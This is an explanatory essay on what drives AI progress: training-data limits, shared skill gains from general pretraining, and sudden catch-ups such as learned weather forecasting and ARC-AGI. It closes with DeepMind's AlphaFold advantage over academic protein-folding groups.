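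A larger dataset can help even before a network has seen every image in a smaller one. Researchers at Google later switched from the 300 million images to nearly 3 billion, and *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that the model was better even before it had trained on 300 million images. Repetition therefore can't have been the smaller set's only weakness. Greater variety or better labels in the larger set could explain the early gain.

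### How much text is left?

Text is plentiful but finite. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's summary gives a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They started from about 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, assumed that 10% to 40% was good enough for training, and allowed for developers training on the same text several times.

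The largest training sets at the time held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year, while the stock of text grew by at most 10%. At that pace, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues expect training sets to match the stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. The same group had earlier expected high-quality text to run out by 2026, but developers then learned to make better use of it, according to PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out of human-written*.

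Training on the same text repeatedly helps up to a point. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which repetition made up for losing as much as 75% of the text. Further repetition helps less and can eventually hurt. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that, with only 200 million training tokens, a model got worse after too many passes, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Text will run short sooner in some areas, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematical and medical text, and languages other than English.

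Models can also produce training data. In an early version, Banko and Brill had ten copies of a program label new text and kept the labels on which all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% after 100 million words, then fell to 95.9% after 500 million. Training on correct labels for the full billion words gave 98.8%. Language models that train on their own answers in mathematics and code have an advantage, because automatic checks can remove many of the wrong ones.

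### Archives that nobody could use

Chess is the clearest evidence that large datasets do not always set off fast progress. Players have recorded their games for centuries, but early programs made hardly any use of them. In 1991, Deep Blue's designers had access to 700,000 grandmaster games, which contained some 56 million positions at about 80 per game. A quarter of a century later, AlphaGo learned to predict human moves in Go from only 30 million positions. Deep Blue used its archive mainly to choose openings and relied on search for the rest of the game. No computer in 1991 could have trained a chess version of AlphaGo's first stage on those games.

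Language AI was slow to benefit from large datasets. Banko and Brill quote an estimate that the web already held more than 500 billion words in 2001. The methods of the time mostly memorised short phrases, which was enough to improve translation but not to write an essay or answer an unfamiliar question. The Transformer, which could make much better use of long passages, came in 2017.

Sometimes a field has plenty of examples but lacks the right ones. Face detection improved sharply around 2000, when three different algorithms performed about equally well. In Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, the computer vision researcher Alexei Efros attributes this improvement to the realisation that programs also needed examples of pictures without faces.

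### When data is the limiting input

The scaling law behind the Chinchilla rule gives a way to tell whether a model is short of data. As *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, it splits a language model's loss into three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can remove, the second term is the loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the loss from training on only D tokens of text. Suppose the second term is 0.20, the third is 0.05 and both exponents are 0.3. Ten times as much text then lowers the loss by 0.025, while ten times as many parameters lower it by 0.10, so the model is limited more by its size than by its data. If the two values were swapped, it would be limited more by its data.

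A large dataset can therefore set off fast progress in a field where the third term is the biggest and researchers already have methods and computers that can use more examples. Image recognition was in that position around 2010. Protein shape prediction was in the same position later, after biologists had spent decades filling a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Chess was not in that position, because programs could improve through search without learning from games.

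Robotic grasping may now be short of data, since few people record how they pick things up. Pinto and Gupta needed 700 robot hours to record 50,000 grasp attempts. At that rate, one robot would have to work continuously for almost two years to collect as many examples as the ImageNet contest supplied.

Before paying for more data, researchers can check whether they are short of it by training the same method on a tenth of what they have and then on all of it. If the error is still falling steadily, more examples should help. But the check can mislead. Banko and Brill's first curve, which stopped at a million words, seemed to be levelling off partly because they had plotted it on an ordinary scale instead of a logarithmic one.

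## Why did many skills improve together after general pretraining?

Chess, Go and image recognition each needed a program of their own, and a better chess program was no help in recognising photographs. Language models broke this pattern. When OpenAI followed GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in March 2023, one new model did better in law, medicine, mathematics and programming. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the two:

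| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, out of 400 | 213 | 298 |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 53% | 75% |
| SAT mathematics, out of 800 | 590 | 700 |
| HumanEval, short programming problems | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Codeforces, rating in programming contests | 260 | 392 |
| AP English Literature, out of 5 | 2 | 2 |

The gains were uneven. GPT-4's Codeforces rating of 392 was still in the bottom 5% of contestants, and its English literature grade was the same as GPT-3.5's. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, GPT-4 scored 30 points out of 150, below GPT-3.5's 36.

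OpenAI also overstated how GPT-4 compared with human law graduates when it put the model's bar exam score at about the 90th percentile. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, pointed out that this figure was based on February sittings in Illinois, when many candidates are retaking an exam they failed in July. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile. Among people who passed, he estimated that it was near the middle overall, at the 48th percentile, but only at the 15th on the essays.

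Newer models take on whole assignments as well as exam questions. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, December 2025) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) claims records in legal work, scientific work and multistep professional projects. The legal test requires a model to find the relevant facts in several documents and write something that meets every requirement of a brief, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

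Those newer results compare models with other models, so they don't show where GPT-6.2 Astra falls in the human range. The models also weren't always scored on the same set of tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that on the test of professional projects, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113.

### One objective for every kind of text

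In pretraining, a language model predicts the next word of contracts, proofs, computer programs and medical notes alike. Its loss on a word is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Raising p from 25% to 50% lowers the loss on that word from 1.39 to 0.69, whatever the subject. The loss over all the training text is

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …

where L₁ is the loss on one kind of text, w₁ is that kind's share of the total, and so on.

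Suppose legal writing makes up 2% of the training text. An adjustment to the network that lowers the loss on legal writing alone by 0.10 lowers the total loss by 0.002. One that lowers the loss on every kind of text by only 0.01 lowers the total by 0.01, five times as much. Keeping track of who did what in a long passage, for example, helps with a contract, a novel and a word problem in arithmetic. Training therefore pushes hardest towards skills that help with many kinds of text, though a network with enough capacity can learn narrow ones too.

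One larger pretraining run can improve ten skills, whereas a laboratory with a separate program for each would have to pay for ten larger training runs. Some of those skills may be ones nobody would have paid to develop separately. The skills may not improve equally, because a subject that rarely appears in the training text has little influence on the loss.

### How much do the scores have in common?

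OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute, so we can't tell from the exam results how much of the gain came from scale. Open models are more informative. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes from one developer, usually built by the same recipe.

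They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. This average captured nearly 80% of the variation, compared with the roughly one eighth expected if the eight benchmarks were unrelated and equally variable. A second component emphasised mathematics and code, and a third mostly programming. Together, the three captured about 97%.

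Within each family, the main component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, even for StarCoder, a family trained specifically on code. Compute explained more than 90% of the variation, but most families have only three to five models, and a straight line often fits so few points well. The finding is more convincing because it recurs across many families.

Ruan and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar findings. Ilić found that one factor explained 85% of performance on two public leaderboards, while Burnell and colleagues needed three factors to explain 82% of the variation on another set of tests. The number of factors evidently depends on the tests and models analyzed.

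Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). Such a pattern could indicate general intelligence or achievement, the two possibilities named in the paper's subtitle. Correlations alone can't distinguish them, because a model that has read more text might score better everywhere without being better at unfamiliar problems, just as a student can do well in every subject by studying a lot.

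The 80% figure also depends on comparing very unequal models. When a sample includes both small and large models, the large ones tend to score higher on everything, which makes the common factor look strong. Differences between skills should matter more among the few best models of a given month.

### Fitting one scale to 38 benchmarks

Ho and colleagues built the capability score behind their estimate of algorithmic progress by assuming that a single number can describe each model. A model's predicted score on a benchmark is

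1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On their scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 would score 31% and GPT-5 would score 79%.

The data contain 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of what 179 models and 38 benchmarks could produce. The fitting program chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. Two models with no test in common can still be compared, because other models have scores on both of their tests. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues set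 the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, at 0. They also set its slope at 1.

The evidence that skills improve together is how well this single number predicts a model's scores, since the procedure would give every model a number even if its skills were unrelated. The number explained 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. That supports a large shared component, but models can still specialise. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a software benchmark, as did Google's Gemini models on a benchmark that uses images.

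### Leaked questions, similar tests and later training

Scores could rise together without shared learning if test questions are in the training data. A larger model will probably remember more of them in every subject, and that alone would produce a common factor. OpenAI scored GPT-4's exams with and without the questions it found in the training data and reported the lower score, but such a search can miss reworded questions.

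Private tests are a better check, and GPT-5.4 Pro's results on FrontierMath Tier 4 showed no sign of leaked answers.

Still, models with similar scores on familiar tests can differ on less familiar ones. In developers' own figures, collected by Buntz, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all scored between 76% and 81% on a coding benchmark, but scored 53%, 38% and 31% respectively on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to resist memorisation. Memorisation could explain some of this contrast, though the developers may also have put different amounts of effort into such puzzles.

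The similarity of the tests is a more serious problem. All eight of Ruan and colleagues' benchmarks use text, and most consist of short questions. Ho and colleagues think their own collection is probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two would effectively double its weight. A general factor drawn from such collections describes performance on written problems, and it could be much weaker if half the tests involved driving or handling objects.

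Ruan and colleagues partly answer this objection. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they fitted a formula that uses a model's scores on simpler tests to predict how well it performs as an agent, acting over several steps. The formula accurately predicted GPT-4's results. But it relied heavily on the programming scores, so the shared factor was not the whole explanation even here.

Another possible explanation, that developers taught each skill separately after pretraining, is weak for the early models. Ruan and colleagues found the common factor in their main analysis, which used only models without that later training. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before training from human feedback and 74.0% after.

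Training after pretraining matters more now. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its general capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Developers train reasoning models partly on mathematics and code that a program can check. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of that training, because developers moved their best work to reasoning models. Still, pretraining alone no longer explains the pace of improvement. OpenAI also trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the conventions of law, sales, finance and accounting in the documents it writes. Skills in law and accounting might improve in the same release because the developer worked on both.

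### Minutes in one field, seconds in another

Common progress doesn't mean equal ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human professional. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended this measure from software to other fields by reusing published benchmark scores. It assumes that the chance of success falls with task length as

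1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where h is the model's horizon, t is the length of the task and β is how much harder longer tasks are. For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR set β at 0.6, its average on software tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon should then complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

| Field | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
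| Science questions, contest mathematics and software | about 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's driving software | measured differently | about 20 months |

Computer use improved at a similar rate to mathematics and software but was about two years behind. This matches the 50-fold gap, which is 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months each. On OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, people succeed about 73% of the time and typically take under two minutes, while the best systems scored a little over 40% when Epoch AI made the comparison. The OSWorld paper traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicks can't be the full explanation, because models also did poorly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure as text.

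Driving progressed much more slowly. A 480-fold improvement, such as from one-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks, takes about three years if the doubling time is four months and about fifteen years if it is twenty months. Tesla's software is a separate system, closer to the older pattern in which each field had its own program and improved at its own pace, so its slow progress doesn't show that general pretraining failed to help.

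METR warns that any single benchmark's result is noisy, and its figure for OSWorld is especially uncertain because only overall scores were available. Benchmarks also usually take little effort to score, which makes them easy to train on, and people may choose to build them in fields where they expect progress. For some skills, the measure didn't work at all. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, so video length was a poor guide to difficulty.

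Even so, Ho and colleagues' single score explained 85% of the variation in METR's original time horizons for software and research tasks. This is a useful independent check because they didn't use those results to fit the scale. The check doesn't cover driving or computer use.

### Uneven skills in the newest models

GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but not in software engineering, though the gaps on Epoch AI's indices are small compared with the general rate of progress of 14 points a year. At that rate, the 3 points by which it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software equal less than three months of progress, and the 6-point gap between its own mathematics and software scores equals about five months.

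These domain scores can't show which field has progressed faster in the long run. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method puts every field on the scale of the general index, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Mathematics and software therefore appear to improve at the same overall pace even if one improved faster. The scores can show only that one model or one company's models are unusually strong in a field. A field's score may also be based on as few as two benchmarks.

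Most generations of Claude have been strong in software, but Claude's weakness in mathematics may be fading. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 came within a point of their general scores.

A new model can also get worse at one part of a job while improving at the rest. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, gave GPT-6 Astra simulated projects involving several weeks of work and thousands of files. The model's overall rating was about 90 Elo points above its predecessor's, but its rating for presentation fell. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's impression, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, was that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems yet often failed to work out what the user wanted.

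Models may also be weak at learning from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models get better at a task by attempting it. The results suggested that they struggle to improve this way.

### What a shared pace does to crossing times

The time a skill takes to cross the human range is (R / b) × d, where R / b is the number of doublings it needs and d is the doubling time. General pretraining gives many skills the same d, but not the same R / b. Suppose one skill needs 6 doublings and another needs 24. If compute doubles every 26 months, as it did for chess programs, they take 13 and 52 years to cross. If effective compute doubles every three months, they take 1.5 and 6 years. The second skill still takes four times as long, but the gap shrinks from 39 years to 4.5.

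General pretraining also brings the starting dates for different skills closer together. Chess and retinopathy programs began about forty years apart, whereas a new language model can attempt law, medicine and programming as soon as it is trained. Some of its skills will already be well inside the human range by then and others below it, so the time needed to cross the rest of the range can differ greatly between skills.

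The larger differences will likely remain between skills that appear often in text and skills that don't. Gripping an unfamiliar object depends on forces that people rarely write down, so a robot with a larger language model may plan the movement better and still drop the object. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If horizons in two fields both double every four months, a thousandfold gap puts the slower field a little over three years behind.

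## Why do lagging fields catch up suddenly?

In several fields, specialised methods improved slowly for years while a more general method started out worse but improved faster. The field's best results improved slowly until the general method overtook the specialised ones, and then they appeared to jump.

Two steady trends are enough to produce this. Suppose specialised programs score 50 points on some test and gain 1 point a year, while a general method scores 10 and gains 5 a year. After t years the scores are

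specialised = 50 + t

general = 10 + 5t

| Year | Specialised | General | Best result | System in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 56 | 40 | 56 | 56 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 12 | 62 | 70 | 70 | 62, then 70 |
| 15 | 65 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The best result gains 1 point a year for a decade and then 5 points a year, so it speeds up but doesn't jump. Users see a jump if they switch methods late. Replacing a working system is expensive, so suppose they wait until the general method leads by 8 points. When they switch in year 12, their results go from 62 to 70 at once, a gain that would have taken eight years at the old rate. A contest held only every few years would also show a jump.

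The time to overtake is the starting gap divided by the difference between the two rates of improvement, here 40/4, or 10 years. If the general method gained 3 points a year instead of 5, it would take 20 years. So the date is hard to predict, although anyone who plotted the general method's scores could anticipate that it would eventually overtake.

A sudden jump can have other causes too. Unused data or computers may have built up. The field may have been neglected, so that the method and the inputs both existed but hardly anyone had combined them. Or the test may have changed, so that scores rose more than ability did.

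### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known explanation for why the general method improves faster. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that methods able to use ever more computation win in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which is nearly true over a single project, so they build in their own knowledge of the field. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and an approach based on search and learning overtakes theirs.

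Sutton's first examples are chess and Go. In chess, deep search beat Kasparov, dismaying researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Search and self-play won at Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

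Sutton chose these examples in hindsight and doesn't count the general methods that never caught up. Chess also supports his argument less well than he suggests, since much of the progress after the mid-1990s came from better chess software.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had only moved somewhere else. People still design the networks and label the data, and convolutional networks have a built-in assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. One of his readers answered that both men were right, because learned features had beaten hand-designed ones but the best systems would keep combining built-in constraints with learning. Brooks also expected slowing chip progress and rising costs to make Sutton's approach impractical. Training compute has kept growing fast anyway, though partly because developers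 spent far more, and cost was part of Brooks's objection.

*Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) argues, against Sutton, that most progress came from inventing structures that can use more compute. No amount of compute would let a plain network of the 1990s classify ImageNet. This seems right, but it amends Sutton's argument more than it refutes it. Somebody has to invent the structures that gain more from added compute, as the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM illustrates.

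Sutton's argument is harder to apply to language models. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, points out that a game program can generate its own data, whereas a language model needs text that people wrote. Sutton said in 2025 that such models are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". One reply is that his original argument was about knowledge that researchers encode by hand, which doesn't include web pages. But developers now select training text to suit particular benchmarks, and Rogers sees that as a new way of writing rules by hand.

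Some fields may lack a measurable goal for a general method to optimize. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) notes that chess has airtight rules and is easy to represent as data, while a company may be unable to measure the work that goes into its product. In other fields, built-in knowledge may be too valuable to give up. The physicist Kyle Cranmer, quoted in notes by the physicist and writer Nielsen, says some problems in particle physics are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning unless the network has the right symmetries built in. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and thought the bitter lesson applied more where knowledge of the field is weak.

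### The slow line in weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is a good test of Rezende's suggestion because physicists know the equations well. No person can work out a global forecast by hand, so the comparison is between two kinds of program and doesn't show AI crossing the human range.

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes, estimates the current conditions in each, and solves equations for wind, heat and moisture in small time steps. Halving the width of the boxes takes about eight times the compute. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the leader in the field, shrank its boxes from 210 km wide in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. By that rule, the finer boxes alone required nearly 13,000 times the compute.

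In their study of computing power, Thompson and colleagues found that ten times more compute cut the error in temperature forecasts by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit. The error of American forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. The forecasters' computing power grew 48% a year, so a tenfold increase took almost six years. At that rate, the error would fall by about 2.5 °F over 45 years, close to the actual 2.8 °F. As in chess, the estimated effect of compute also includes the effects of other steady improvements, such as better software and satellites.

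The growing archive of past weather barely contributed to this trend. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2022) points out that physics-based models do not get more accurate as the archive grows. Experts have to improve the models' equations and approximations.

### Learning from past weather

GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, learns from that archive without being programmed with the equations of the atmosphere. It uses snapshots of the world's weather now and six hours ago to predict the weather six hours ahead. Each snapshot holds 227 quantities at about a million points. The first part of the network condenses these onto a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe. Sixteen layers then pass information between mesh points, near and far, and a final part converts the result into a change in the weather at each original point. GraphCast uses each forecast as input for the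 next, so forty rounds cover ten days.

GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters, fewer than AlexNet. Its training data covered 1979 to 2017, in roughly 57,000 snapshots. Training minimised the squared error of its forecasts, at first over six hours and later over as much as three days, so that the network learned to handle errors in its own earlier predictions. This took about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips.

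GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. ECMWF's best physics-based forecast had a finer resolution but took about an hour on a supercomputer. In tests on weather from 2018, GraphCast had a lower error than ECMWF's forecast on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time. Most of the combinations where it did worse were in the stratosphere, which had little weight in its training.

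GraphCast also beat Pangu-Weather, which Huawei had published about a month earlier, on 99.2% of the 252 measures Huawei had reported. Pangu-Weather uses separate Transformer networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so it can forecast a week in seven 24-hour steps instead of 28 six-hour ones.

When a storm's position is uncertain, a forecaster can reduce the squared error by blurring the storm over a wide area, so the scoring might have favoured the learned model. Lam and colleagues checked this by blurring both forecasts by the best amount for each. GraphCast still scored better on 88.0% of the measures.

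ECMWF then built its own learned model, AIFS, and began running it operationally in February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that training takes about three days and a ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on one graphics processor. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) estimates that AIFS is about 1,000 times as energy-efficient as conventional systems. In the northern hemisphere, AIFS forecasts made several days ahead were as good as physics-based forecasts with 12 to 24 hours less lead time.

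That lead of 12 to 24 hours equals roughly four to nine years of progress at the old trend, although the two studies measured different things in different places. According to Thompson and colleagues' fitted lines, forecasting one day further ahead adds about half a degree to the temperature error, and removing half a degree takes about nine years of growth in compute.

AIFS is worse than the physics-based model at some tasks. It forecasts too little heavy rain, and the physics-based model is better at predicting falls of more than 10 mm. ECMWF also runs both kinds of model as ensembles, sets of about 50 forecasts that show the range of likely outcomes. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that the learned ensemble is up to 25% better on some measures but worse high in the atmosphere. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that the physics-based ensemble was better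 at predicting wind speed near the ground after statistical corrections to both, but the study covered a short period that did not include every season.

Researchers have kept extending the learned models to new tasks. A version that includes ocean waves cut the error in wave height by about 10%, equivalent to roughly one extra day of lead time (*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS*, 2026). *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

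Rezende was right that knowledge of a field remains useful even in systems that rely mostly on a learned model. An earlier version of AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall, so Moldovan and colleagues added a final layer that turns negative values into zero. When they retrained the model without this layer, most of the improvement in its rain forecasts disappeared.

### Where the training data came from

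Physics-based models helped produce the data used to train the learned models. GraphCast was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Instruments measure the atmosphere only at scattered places and times, so ECMWF filled the gaps by combining their readings with forecasts from its physics-based model. Lam and colleagues say their method depends on such data and should not be regarded as a replacement for traditional forecasting.

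GraphCast was also scored against ERA5, so copying ERA5's mistakes would not have hurt its score. This can't explain all of the learned models' lead, because AIFS was about a day ahead on rainfall when Moldovan and colleagues checked it against weather stations.

AIFS still depends on the physics-based system every day, because it starts each forecast from that system's estimate of current conditions. When ECMWF upgraded the physics-based system in May 2026, it had to retune AIFS to match (ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*). ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental model that forecasts directly from observations, without that estimate. If it becomes accurate enough, the general method could keep improving without the physics-based one.

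Weather forecasting caught up suddenly mostly because of a real overhang. The archive and the chips already existed, but earlier methods could not use them to produce better forecasts. Neglect probably contributed too, because image recognition had shown what neural networks could do in 2012, yet serious attempts to apply them to global weather came only towards 2020. The way forecasts are scored explains little of the improvement, judging by the fall from 90.3% to 88.0% after blurring.

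### Translation, Hex and ARC-AGI

Machine translation switched methods even faster. The older systems stored translations of short phrases and combined them, while a neural system reads the whole sentence before translating it. Philipp Koehn's *Neural Machine Translation* (2017) describes the change at the field's yearly contest. In 2015 there was one purely neural entry, and it trailed the best older systems. In 2016 neural systems won for nearly every pair of languages, and by 2017 almost all the entries were neural. Google began replacing its older system late in 2016 and reported about 60% fewer errors on simple sentences. Google's users got two years of research progress in one step, like the users in year 12 of the numerical example.

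Neglect explains little of this sudden improvement, because large companies and many universities were already working on translation. Koehn notes that researchers had proposed similar networks in the 1990s, when computers were too slow to train them on enough text. The existing translated documents were therefore an overhang that researchers could use only with both faster hardware and better networks. The test had not changed, although its simple sentences probably made Google's new system look better than it was.

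Hex is closer to a case of neglect, although researchers had neglected the combination of method and hardware rather than the game itself. Computers passed human players on large boards only in 2020, "despite sustained attention from games researchers", as Jones puts it. AlphaZero had appeared in 2017, and Jones's experiments showed how well its method suits Hex. The compute needed for larger boards explains part of the delay, but Go had received that kind of compute years earlier, while Hex had few players and no sponsor of similar size.

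ARC-AGI is a series of tests that people find easy and AI systems find hard. The first, from 2019, consists of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, specialised programs improved from about 20% in 2020 to 33% before the 2024 contest and 55% by its end. General language models scored far lower, with GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024. Then OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% in December 2024, and Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% by July 2026.

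Much of o3's jump was probably an overhang. DeepSeek's later results suggest that older models may have had abilities that nobody had yet drawn out. Test-time compute also helped, but the gain was small for the amount used, since 172 times as much raised o3's score only to 87.5%. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, which exaggerates its lead over models that weren't trained on them.

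ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model at release scored 0.5%. On the foundation's standard test setup, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different setup, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. The extra 37 points came from the software around the model. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is a fairer measure of progress because the setup stayed the same, though developers could by then have trained their models on similar games. Neglect can hardly explain the rise, since the leading companies were competing on the test within months. Scores started near zero partly because the foundation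 looks for tasks that people can do and current models can't. Scores that low can't show how much models had already improved at such games before March.

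## How much did well-funded teams matter?

In 2018 about ten researchers at DeepMind entered and won a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Dozens of university groups had competed in it for years. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists want to compute that shape because measuring it in a laboratory is slow and expensive. No person can do the calculation by hand, so the standard of comparison is a laboratory measurement rather than a human expert.

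DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best-known case of a wealthy newcomer speeding up a field. It is also unusually informative because academic groups later rebuilt it and tested which ingredients it needed.

### Protein folding before and after DeepMind

The organisers of CASP (the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have tested programs every two years since 1994, using proteins whose measured shapes are not yet public. The main score is

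GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, P₂ is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 30% within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 85% within 4 and 95% within 8 scores 67.5. Random predictions score about 20, and a score above 90 means that even the small details are right.

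Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who also competed in 2018, reviewed the contest in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*. Scores on the hardest proteins had hardly moved for about ten years. They began to rise in 2014 and 2016 because academic groups had learned to use information about which positions tend to change together across related proteins. Two such positions are probably close together in the folded shape, because when a mutation changes one amino acid, a second mutation can restore its fit with a neighbour.

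In the 2018 CASP contest, AlphaFold accurately predicted 24 of the 43 hardest targets, by DeepMind's count, compared with 14 for the next best method. The contest's organisers reported "dramatic progress" in *Critical assessment of methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019). AlQuraishi estimated the gain at about 1.8 times the recent average, but warned that this average came from only a few contests. He also pointed out that academic groups had made an equally large gain between 2014 and 2016, which received few headlines.

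The 2020 result was far ahead of the normal pace of progress. AlQuraishi reports in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 and made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. On the hardest proteins, DeepMind's median rose from just under 60 in 2018 to 87 in 2020. AlQuraishi had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s.

### Why the universities fell behind

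AlQuraishi attributed about half of AlphaFold's 2018 advantage to a few simple ideas and half to sophisticated engineering. Most earlier programs predicted only whether two amino acids touch. AlphaFold gave a probability to each possible range of distances between them, then looked for the shape with the lowest total cost, where each pair of amino acids adds

cost = −ln p

and p is the probability of the distance that the shape gives them. A distance with a probability of 60% costs 0.5, and one with a probability of 5% costs 3.0. (The real system also corrects for distances that are common in all proteins.) The team tried much more complicated ways of folding the chain and discovered halfway through the contest that simply lowering this cost worked as well.

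Academic groups already had most of AlphaFold's components. Jinbo Xu's group had published a method for predicting distances a few weeks before the results, and Yang Zhang's group had better software for folding the chain. AlQuraishi thought the two together might have rivalled AlphaFold. But the groups kept their methods secret until each contest was over, so they learned from one another only every two years, while DeepMind's researchers could presumably share results all the time. University laboratories also employed hardly any professional software engineers. On this account, DeepMind's money paid for engineers, computers and a single team that could try many ideas quickly.

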